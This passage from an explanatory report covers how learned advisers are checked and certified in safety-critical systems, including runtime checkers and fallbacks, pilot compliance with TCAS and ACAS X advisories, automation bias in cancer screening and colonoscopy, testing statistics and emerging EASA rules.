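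### Wrong measurements and missing hazards

A checker can approve a dangerous action if its position or speed data is wrong. For example, if an obstacle is 51 m from the car but the sensor measures 57 m, the checker accepts "keep the same speed", which needs 54 m. At the next check, the measured distance is 53 m and emergency braking starts, but the true distance is 47 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

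Such an error may show up as a sudden jump in the measurements, a value outside the possible range or a signal that stops updating. Engineers add monitors for these signs, and a safety margin for errors too small to detect. Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can still fly the aircraft, but a driverless car has nobody to take over, so it probably needs to stop if its checker fails, while its brakes and remaining sensors still allow it.

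A hazard missing from the checker's model is harder to notice, because every calculation can look normal until the accident. In the last row of the traffic table, the checker approves a gap of 27 m on the assumption that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If that car hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly, the car behind hits it at about 15 m/s.

Errors in a model sometimes show up while the system is running. If a car keeps slowing down less than its model predicts, the road may be more slippery than the model allows for. Engineers can then widen the range of disturbances that the checker accounts for, but cars will have to keep larger gaps.

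Running the same software on more computers doesn't catch an omission, because every copy misses the same thing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, which are less likely to fail in the same way. It also extends the Simplex idea to perception, where the mistake may be an undetected obstacle rather than a bad steering command.

### A fallback that makes things worse

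A fallback that is safe in most states can be dangerous in others. For example, a sudden pull-up could be disastrous while an aircraft is connected to a refuelling tanker. This problem can appear in testing, when a recovery damages the vehicle, or in operation, when no recovery from the current state passes the check.

Engineers use *interlocks* to block the fallback where they know it is unsafe. Auto GCAS doesn't start its manoeuvre during refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is too slow to carry it out. An interlock doesn't provide a different fallback, so in those situations the aircraft has no automatic protection against hitting the ground.

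A system can also have several fallbacks. The related Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System considers nine manoeuvres. A common approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then start it, which prevents many unnecessary interventions. But each additional fallback needs checking, and waiting for the last one leaves no alternative if it fails.

Different hazards can require conflicting fallbacks. An aircraft might need to dive to avoid another aircraft but climb to avoid the ground. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate safety systems are easier to verify, and a decision module can respond to the most urgent danger first. The aircraft may then leave its permitted airspace to avoid the ground, which is usually the better outcome but still breaks a safety rule.

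### Late checks and repeated switching

A correct check can come too late. Suppose the car is 55 m from the obstacle and the checker accepts "keep the same speed" on the assumption that the next check is 0.2 seconds away. If the computer is busy and the next check comes after 0.5 seconds, the car is 45 m from the obstacle but needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that Simplex guarantees safety only if both the decision module and the safety controller run in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee, even if the complex controller works correctly. Missed deadlines and missing "heartbeats" (regular messages that a component sends while it is working) reveal such a fault.

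Engineers can shorten the check by calculating more of it in advance. They can also set a timer that starts the fallback if no approval arrives. The timer and the fallback must keep running when the checker's computer fails, and the previous check must have allowed for the timer's delay.

Control can switch repeatedly between the adviser and the checker near the limit of what the checker permits. In traffic, for example, an adviser may keep closing the gap to the car ahead. The checker applies the brakes, the gap widens, the adviser regains control and the car speeds up again. Passengers notice the jerking, and the brakes wear out faster. The repeated switching can also make the system unstable, as switching between learned controllers can.

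One remedy is to use separate limits for starting and ending an intervention. For example, the fallback could take over at a gap of 50 m and return control only at 60 m. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a course that avoids the ground. Other systems wait for a person to restart the main controller. All of these keep the less efficient fallback in control for longer.

A safety filter can also help, because it changes commands gradually. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* says filters eliminate rapid switching, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists rapid switching as one of their drawbacks, so engineers still need to test for it on the actual vehicle. *Synergistic Simplex* describes another approach, Neural Simplex, in which the safety controller sends information back to the complex controller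 to reduce unnecessary interventions. If the fallback still takes over often, the adviser probably needs correcting, since every intervention depends on both the checker and the fallback working.

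## Do people make better decisions with automated advice?

A shield or a fallback can act on its own, but much automated advice has no effect unless a person follows it. People may ignore good advice, follow bad advice, or pay less attention once they have an adviser. The results so far vary widely. Automated advice has brought clear gains in breast cancer screening, but some pilots have flown in the opposite direction to the one their collision avoidance system advised.

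### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm goes off in 99% of dangerous situations and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe, so the alarm gives 99 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. Only about 2% of its alerts are correct. If its designers cut false alerts to 1% of safe situations, it would give 999 false alerts, and about 9% of all its alerts would be correct. These percentages are low mainly because danger is so rare. If 1 situation in 10 were dangerous, 69% of the original alarm's alerts would be correct.

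Someone who hears fifty false alarms for every real one learns that ignoring the alarm usually has no consequences. Responding also takes effort and may disrupt other work, so people respond late, look for confirmation first or switch the alarm off. This can be a serious mistake even when the alarm is right only 2% of the time. On average, responding is still worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than 50 times as bad as the effort and disruption it causes, and a mid-air collision is far worse than fifty unnecessary climbs.

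Designers can raise the alarm's threshold, but the alarm then misses more real dangers. The numbers in this table are invented, including the share of alarms that people respond to.

| Threshold | Dangers caught (of 100) | False alarms | Alarm is right | People respond | Dangers averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 4,995 | 2% | 50% | 50 |
| Medium | 95 | 999 | 9% | 90% | 86 |
| High | 80 | 100 | 44% | 95% | 76 |

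The low threshold detects the most dangers but averts the fewest, because people ignore half of its alarms. If people responded to every alarm, it would avert the most. The best threshold therefore depends on how often people respond to alarms as well as on the sensor.

### Fewer advisories from ACAS X

Many unwanted resolution advisories come from aircraft that are about to level off. For example, one aircraft may be cruising at 11,000 feet while another climbs to 10,000 feet, where its pilot intends to stop. TCAS II projects the climb forward in a straight line and may issue an advisory, although the controller has planned a safe separation of 1,000 feet. Such encounters are the main cause of operationally undesired advisories in Europe, according to the *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) from EUROCONTROL, the European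 organisation for air traffic management.

The report compares ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, with version 7.1 of TCAS II. EUROCONTROL built a model of close encounters from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data, then simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories. When pilots followed their advisories, its safety benefit was also 16% to 24% greater, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. A paper from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, estimates that ACAS Xa would make near mid-air collisions about 20% less likely.

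ACAS Xa is better than TCAS II at distinguishing dangerous encounters from harmless ones. Raising TCAS II's alert threshold could not have both reduced alerts and improved safety, because the system would have missed more dangerous encounters.

ACAS Xa still has some drawbacks. In the simulations, it issued an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. The aircraft converged very slowly in all the encounters without an advisory, and EUROCONTROL found that the missing advisories did not reduce safety. TCAS II did better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, though this difference was about a tenth of ACAS Xa's overall advantage. ACAS Xa also failed more often to give a traffic advisory at least five seconds before telling the pilot to manoeuvre (104 encounters against 71). EUROCONTROL recommended accepting the system,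 and a regulation from the European Union (2025) now allows airliners to carry it instead of TCAS II.

The simulated pilots either responded in the standard way that TCAS II assumes or did not respond at all, but real pilots are less predictable. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that treating all encounters alike in simulations can underestimate the risk of collision in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond.

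### How often pilots follow advisories

When TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder can send it to radar stations on the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used these messages to compare the advisories with what the aircraft did. The data came from the busiest part of European airspace and covered 12 months and more than nine million flight hours. The study assessed 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

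Drozdowski and Michalski's *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* reports that pilots followed only 38% of collision-avoidance advisories, and in 58% of cases did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, gives a figure of 34% for opposite manoeuvres alone.

The 38% figure is probably too harsh a measure of compliance because it was taken eight seconds after the advisory, when even a pilot who responds in the standard way may not have complied yet. If a level aircraft receives an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot has five seconds to react and the aircraft needs another 3.1 seconds to reach that rate, or 8.1 seconds in total. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute needs about 11.2 seconds to comply with the same advisory.

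Compliance was much better twelve seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Michalski and Drozdowski also devised a second measure that allows for reaction time and the aircraft's limited acceleration. FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots failed to reach the required vertical speed after a climb or descend advisory, even with a generous margin. Real compliance is therefore better than the headline suggests, but much worse than in simulations where every pilot responds correctly.

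Aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when pilots followed the advisory correctly than when they did not. In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so the other crew usually had no instructions that could make up for the first crew's mistake.

The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Lack of practice may matter more than irritation at frequent false alarms, because these advisories are rare. There was one initial advisory for about every 7,200 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one roughly every ten years. Airline pilots complied better than cargo, military and business pilots, while the type of aircraft made no significant difference. This is consistent with an effect of training, but airline pilots also make different flights and use different airports.

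### Conflicting advice over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

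Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller could not see these advisories and repeated his instruction for the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

Both crews could have avoided the collision by following TCAS or by following the controller. TCAS had coordinated its two advisories to move the aircraft apart, and the controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But TCAS and the controller did not exchange information, and the rules at the time were inconsistent about which one pilots should follow.

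Aviation authorities responded by giving TCAS clear priority. The Swiss civil aviation office (FOCA) states in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts an instruction from air traffic control. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. TCAS gives better advice in the last seconds because it updates once per second and coordinates with the other aircraft. The radar tracks in Michalski and Drozdowski's data updated only every four seconds.

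The rule helps only if pilots follow it, and the radar data from almost two decades later show that many don't. A better advisory system can reduce the resulting risk. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, ACAS Xa's safety benefit was about 47% greater than TCAS II's when one pilot in an encounter did not respond, a larger advantage than when both pilots complied.

### Automation bias and disuse

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine, and *disuse* is ignoring or switching off good advice. The radar study found that some crews did not follow advisories. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, also reports that an average of 50 aircraft a day were flying in a mode that issues traffic advisories but no resolution advisories.

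Reducing one of these errors often increases the other. Suppose an adviser is right in 90 of 100 decisions, each with two options. A person who always follows it is also right 90 times. The next table shows three people who sometimes overrule it.

| Person | Good advice accepted (of 90) | Bad advice rejected (of 10) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 88 | 1 | 89 |
| Selective | 87 | 6 | 93 |
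| Sceptical | 75 | 8 | 83 |

The sceptical person catches the most bad advice but makes the most mistakes, because 15 of their 23 interventions overrule good advice. When there are two options, human review improves on the adviser only if more than half of the interventions are correct. This is difficult when the adviser is rarely wrong, because there is little bad advice to find.

A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed how strong automation bias can be among professionals. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment measured the effect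 of wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether advice that is usually right would help overall.

### Breast cancer screening with AI

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether automated advice improves decisions across a complete breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every Swedish screening mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

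*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The researchers counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

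| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening led to no more than 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole range is within the 20% limit, but it includes a possible increase, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. The statistical evidence that AI increased sensitivity is stronger.

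Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers. In this report's terms, screening became more efficient and apparently more reliable, with no measured loss of safety.

Based on the table, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. AI screening thus found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and longer follow-up is needed to find out.

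False alarms are common here too. By these figures, about 30% of the women whom radiologists called back in the AI group had cancer, compared with 25% in the other group. Both percentages are far higher than the hypothetical alarm's 2%, mainly because screening wrongly flagged only 1.5% of healthy women.

MASAI is strong evidence because it randomized patients and measured both missed and detected cancers. However, it tested the AI system together with a particular division of work. It doesn't show how often radiologists accepted a wrong risk score or how well they would read mammograms if the system were suddenly unavailable.

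### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

A 2025 study looked at that last question in colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible *polyps* (growths in the bowel) on the doctor's screen. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer, so a common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, which introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared 795 examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

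One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the system and searched less carefully without it. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when such a system was running. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and several other things changed as well:

- **Workload.** The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more.
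- **Organisation.** New technology often brings new procedures, which the study did not measure.
- **Patients.** The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, and more patients were sedated. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but others may remain. The change in sex probably doesn't explain the result, because men have more adenomas.
- **Time spent looking.** The study did not report how long doctors inspected the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.
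- **Season.** *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal changes could also play a part.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so a change of habit seems more plausible. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the drop may have been mostly in less dangerous growths, although the study was too small to be sure.

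A later prospective trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

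| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI system helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After the researchers removed it, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Almost all of the apparent improvement in the inexperienced doctors' 36.3% disappears after adjustment for differences between patients.

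The two studies don't fully contradict each other. They used different AI systems and measures, and the Polish doctors switched between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Norwegian trial had few doctors and always used the same order of phases, but it followed each doctor for longer and adjusted for more of the relevant differences. Taken together, the studies show that lasting loss of skill is possible but not established.

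Whether AI helps while in use also varies. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which detection rose from 36.7% to 44.7% with AI. But her own hospital found no significant difference when it tried a system for three months in routine practice, and it did not continue using it.

### Explanations, confidence and a first judgement

Designers often add an explanation to help people recognize bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, tested such explanations on three tasks, including judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions. The automated adviser was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

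Showing the adviser's confidence works better in principle. Suppose the adviser reports high confidence in 80% of cases, and is right in 95% of those and 70% of the rest. Someone who always follows it is right 90% of the time. Someone who follows it only when its confidence is high, and is right in 80% of the remaining cases, is right 92% of the time overall. But if the person also finds the remaining cases hard and gets only 65% of them right, the total falls to 89%.

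In a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped participants trust the adviser at the right times but did not make their decisions more accurate. As in the calculation, better-placed trust helps only if the person has knowledge that the adviser lacks.

People can also form their own judgement before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people, who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first and could then revise their choice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. With these designs, people accepted wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, so a designer who relied on user satisfaction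 would probably have rejected those designs.

All three experiments used low-stakes tasks and non-experts, so they are only weak evidence about doctors and pilots. Deciding before seeing the advice also takes time. A radiologist could record an opinion before seeing the risk score, but a pilot with five seconds to respond to "climb" should not stop to form one.

There is less direct evidence for training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. The Norwegian trial found no such lasting benefit. For pilots, IFATCA recommends recurrent training, and the airline association IATA planned in 2025 to add compliance figures to the flight data it shares with airlines. Both measures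 address how rarely pilots experience an advisory, but neither source reports a controlled test of whether they work.

### Restricting the operator as little as possible

Another approach is to give people fewer instructions and make clear which ones matter for safety. Tumova and Dimarogonas present a method for advising a person which moves to avoid near a robot, and they work out mathematically which instructions are indispensable.

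Their algorithm starts by marking every unsafe state, such as one in which the human and the robot hold the same piece. It then marks every state from which all possible moves lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until no more states can be marked. A state in which the human has even one safe move stays unmarked, because advice can steer the human towards that move. Finally, the algorithm advises the human against every move that leads to a marked state. If the starting state is marked, no advice can keep the system safe.

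The researchers call this *hard* advice. Hard advice removes an option from a planner, but a person can still choose that option, so here the term means advice the person must follow for the system to stay safe. *Soft* advice discourages a move that is safe but would lead to more restrictions later, and the person may ignore it.

Adding soft advice can reduce the total number of restrictions a person faces. Suppose a warehouse worker has three options at a junction. The first leads into the robot's path, the second leads to an aisle where the worker must avoid two moves at every later turn, and the third leads to an aisle with no restrictions. Hard advice rules out only the first option. If the worker then takes the second, they face one restriction at the junction and two at each of the next 99 turns, for a total of 199 over 100 turns. If the system also gives soft advice against the second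 option, a worker who follows it faces two restrictions at the junction and none afterwards.

The researchers measure the burden as the average number of discouraged moves per turn over a very long run, assuming the human makes the most restrictive choices the advice allows. In the example, this average is 2 with hard advice alone and 0 when soft advice is added. If the worker takes the second aisle despite the soft advice, nobody is in danger and the system switches to the advice for that aisle. If the worker ignores hard advice, the system has to stop immediately.

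The method counts every discouraged move equally, although giving up a shortcut may bother a worker much more than giving up a detour. It can also require a lot of computation, because the algorithm compares every possible combination of soft advice, up to about a million for 20 moves that it could discourage. Tumova and Dimarogonas did not test the method on people or decide how to display the advice. It is therefore unknown whether workers would follow a short list of indispensable instructions more reliably than a long one, and pilots often fail to follow even a single instruction such as "climb".

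## What evidence should be required before learned advice is used?

Neither checkers nor people catch every piece of bad advice, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether an advised system is safe enough to use. Developers usually justify its use with an *assurance argument*, or safety case. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, SCSC (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, describes this as a claim about some property of a system, with supporting arguments and evidence. A typical claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a given job in a given *operational domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work.

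### A safety argument for a rover

The argument below is for the hypothetical rover whose adviser ranks forty possible paths. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A drive of up to 200 metres damages or strands the rover with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 | All the rows below |
| Operational domain | Firm ground, slopes up to 15 degrees, daylight, clean cameras | A survey of the site, and tests that the rover notices when it leaves these conditions |
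| Adviser | Changes only the order in which the planner considers paths | Inspection of the software, and drives with deliberately bad rankings |
| Checker | Passes a path only if tilt and clearance stay within limits, provided that height errors in the map are below 5 centimetres | A proof of the calculation, and measurements of the map's errors |
| Fallback | The rover can stand still until help arrives | Brake tests on the steepest permitted slope, and a power budget for the longest wait |

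The evidence about the adviser concerns how much its advice can affect the system's behaviour, rather than how accurate the advice is. For a rover that uses a learned ranking of paths, engineers can test this by substituting a ranking that puts the worst paths first. If the rover then wastes time but never drives an unsafe path, its safety depends very little on how good the ranking is.

The checker's guarantee holds only if the map is accurate enough, so the engineers would also need evidence of the map's accuracy. They would have to photograph rocks of many shapes in different light with the rover's cameras, then compare the heights in the resulting maps with the real heights.

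The operational domain includes "firm ground" because this checker calculates tilt and clearance but not grip, so it would pass a flat path through the kind of sand that trapped Spirit. The engineers need either good evidence that the site has no soft sand or a second check that detects it. Writing the argument down lets them see this gap before the rover drives.

The claim covers only safety. To show that the advice also makes the rover more reliable or efficient, the developers have to run the same planner with and without it, as MLNav's developers did.

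### What testing can prove

Engineers could also skip the argument and simply test the whole rover many times. If each drive fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n drives without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The solution is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such test series would have included a failure.

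MLNav drove 1,500 simulated terrains without violating a safety limit, which gives an upper bound of 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The result is therefore compatible with one violation in every 500 drives. Stronger claims need far more testing:

| Claimed failure rate | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 drives | 300 drives |
| 1 in 10,000 drives | 30,000 drives |
| 1 in a million drives | 3 million drives |
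| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Aviation regulators set their target for failures that could destroy an airliner at roughly the last of these rates. Even a thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to demonstrate that rate.

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the rover fails once in 30,000 drives, the tests support a bound of only about one failure in 6,300 drives, and the engineers need about 47,000 drives in total to support the original claim. If they repair the fault instead, the earlier drives tested a different system, so they have to start counting again unless they can show that the repair affects nothing else.

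The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A team that drives each of 15 terrains a hundred times has 1,500 drives. But if the terrain largely determines the outcome, they provide little more evidence than 15 trials, and the upper bound is 18% rather than 0.2%.

Learned models make it easy to break this rule by accident. A network with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a team trains 20 such networks and tests each one this way, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, and the team will want to use one that passes. SCSC distinguishes the test data that developers use from *verification data*, which people outside the development team can use for assurance. But it allows the two sets to overlap, and any overlap brings back part of the problem.

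Simulation can supply the hours of operation that real-world testing lacks. EUROCONTROL's comparison of ACAS Xa and TCAS II covered the equivalent of about 30 billion flight hours, enough to measure very rare events. But those hours contain only the kinds of pilots, sensors and encounters included in the model. Simulating more hours reduces the statistical error but not the modelling error. Developers can reduce the modelling error only by comparing the simulator with real drives or flights on things that happen often enough to measure, such as wheel slip or pilots' reaction times.

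### When the adviser and the checker make the same mistake

Since nobody can test a whole system for 340,000 years, engineers try to get very low failure rates by combining parts that fail less rarely. Suppose an adviser recommends something dangerous once in 1,000 decisions and a checker misses one dangerous recommendation in 1,000. It is tempting to multiply the two and get one in a million. The correct formula is

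probability of harm = P(adviser is wrong) × P(checker misses it, given that the adviser is wrong)

If the checker misses a tenth of the errors that this adviser actually makes, the result is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse.

A checker that passed its own tests can easily be this bad in use. Its testers may have measured its miss rate on boulders and steep slopes, which show up clearly in a height map. A well-trained adviser already avoids those, so most of its remaining errors may involve narrow rocks missing from the map it shares with the checker.

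MLNav's network learned from the results of the system's checker, ACE, so wherever ACE wrongly classified a rock as safe, the network learned to do the same. Copying these errors is acceptable in a network meant to predict ACE's results, but the network's approval adds no evidence of safety beyond ACE's own.

Repeated proposals can also get an unsafe path past a good checker. Suppose no safe path exists, and the checker misses each unsafe path with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. After 100 proposals, the chance that it has accepted an unsafe path is 9.5%. Engineers therefore need the miss rate for each decision rather than for each path, and a limit on how many paths the checker may reject before the fallback starts.

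To measure how often the checker misses this adviser's errors, engineers need real errors from this adviser. By the 3/n rule, showing that the checker misses at most 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 errors with none missed. If the adviser is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, it will take about 3 million decisions to produce that many errors. Directly testing that the whole system fails at most once in a million decisions would take the same number, so evaluating the adviser and checker separately doesn't reduce the testing needed.

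It saves testing only if engineers can collect errors faster than they occur in ordinary use, for example by searching a simulator for situations in which the adviser goes wrong. Errors found this way may not be typical. Reliability engineers face a similar problem with duplicated hardware, where one cause, such as heat, can disable both copies. They often assume that 1% to 10% of failures affect both. Without better evidence, the more cautious figure of 10% seems a sensible starting point for an adviser and a checker that share a sensor, and it gives the 1 in 10,000 above.

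### What counts as full and independent verification?

Checking an adviser's outputs well can reduce the evidence required about the adviser. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA applies this idea to AI tools used by approved organisations, such as aircraft manufacturers and maintenance companies. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need *qualification*, a formal demonstration that a tool is dependable enough for its purpose. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

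The paper does not define two important terms, "fully" and "independently". Full verification has to cover what the tool left out as well as what it produced. Suppose a maintenance company uses software to find cracks in X-ray images of engine parts. Of 10,000 images, 20 show a crack. The software marks 118 images, including 18 of the cracked ones. An inspector who examines only the marked images, even if he correctly rejects all 100 false alarms, will not see the two missed cracks. To find those, he would have to examine all 10,000 images, so the software would save almost no work.

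Planning is different because checking one path takes far less work than finding a good one, and if the adviser leaves out a safe path, the rover loses time but isn't put in danger. EASA's principle therefore suits advice to planners much better than it suits tools that search for hidden dangers.

Verification is independent if the verifier can be right when the tool is wrong. A separate program is not independent if it relies on the same faulty measurements. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions show that a person is not fully independent either after seeing the tool's answer. The table applies both tests to systems from earlier sections, although none of them is the kind of aviation tool EASA means.

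| Advice | Verified by | Full? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLNav's ranking | ACE, for every path the rover drives | For tilt and clearance only | Different calculation, same height map |
| LeanPlan's heuristics | A small proof checker | For admissibility only | Yes, but it relies on the same description of the task |
| Claude's routes on Mars | A simulator and the rover's drivers | Whole route, before each drive | Partly, since the drivers had images from the ground |
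| Risk scores in the MASAI trial | One or two radiologists | Every examination | No, since the radiologists saw the AI system's marks |
| HyPlan's estimates | Nothing outside the planner | No | No |

MASAI shows another way to justify advice, which is to compare the results of the whole screening programme with and without AI instead of independently verifying each score. This was possible because missed cancers are common enough to count, at more than one per 1,000 women. Mid-air collisions are too rare for such a trial.

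### Aviation rules in October 2026

Aviation's strict software rules fit learned advice badly. Engineers normally write down what each part should do and then trace the code back to those requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that engineers cannot trace the inner details of a learned model this way, because a training program produced them. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), adds that the usual approach also relies on handing control to a pilot when automation fails. This is a weak safeguard if the pilot has been following the same automation's advice.

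EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship to the people who use them:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to collect information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

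Advice to a pilot is usually Level 1. The levels describe how much authority a system has, not how dangerous it is, so a Level 1 system that tells a pilot to descend may need much stronger evidence than a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin temperature. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on both the risk and how much people rely on the system.

None of the main European documents on learned systems is final yet. EASA published its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They contain general requirements for AI that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period ended in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

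EASA also publishes concept papers, which tell developers what it is likely to expect. Proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026 for comment until 12 August, adds *reinforcement learning* (learning by trial and error), *symbolic AI* (explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Issue 02 covers only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA describes its contents as usable objectives rather than definitive guidance.

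Developers can seek certification before the rules are final, because regulators can write *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for a project that the existing rules don't cover. EASA has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* uses the same approach in Britain, because the specifications for light aircraft don't adequately cover machine learning.

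The detailed engineering standard is also unfinished. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International have worked on it together since 2019, as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a later target of the third quarter of 2026, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft due by 31 December 2026. SAE's first ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments.

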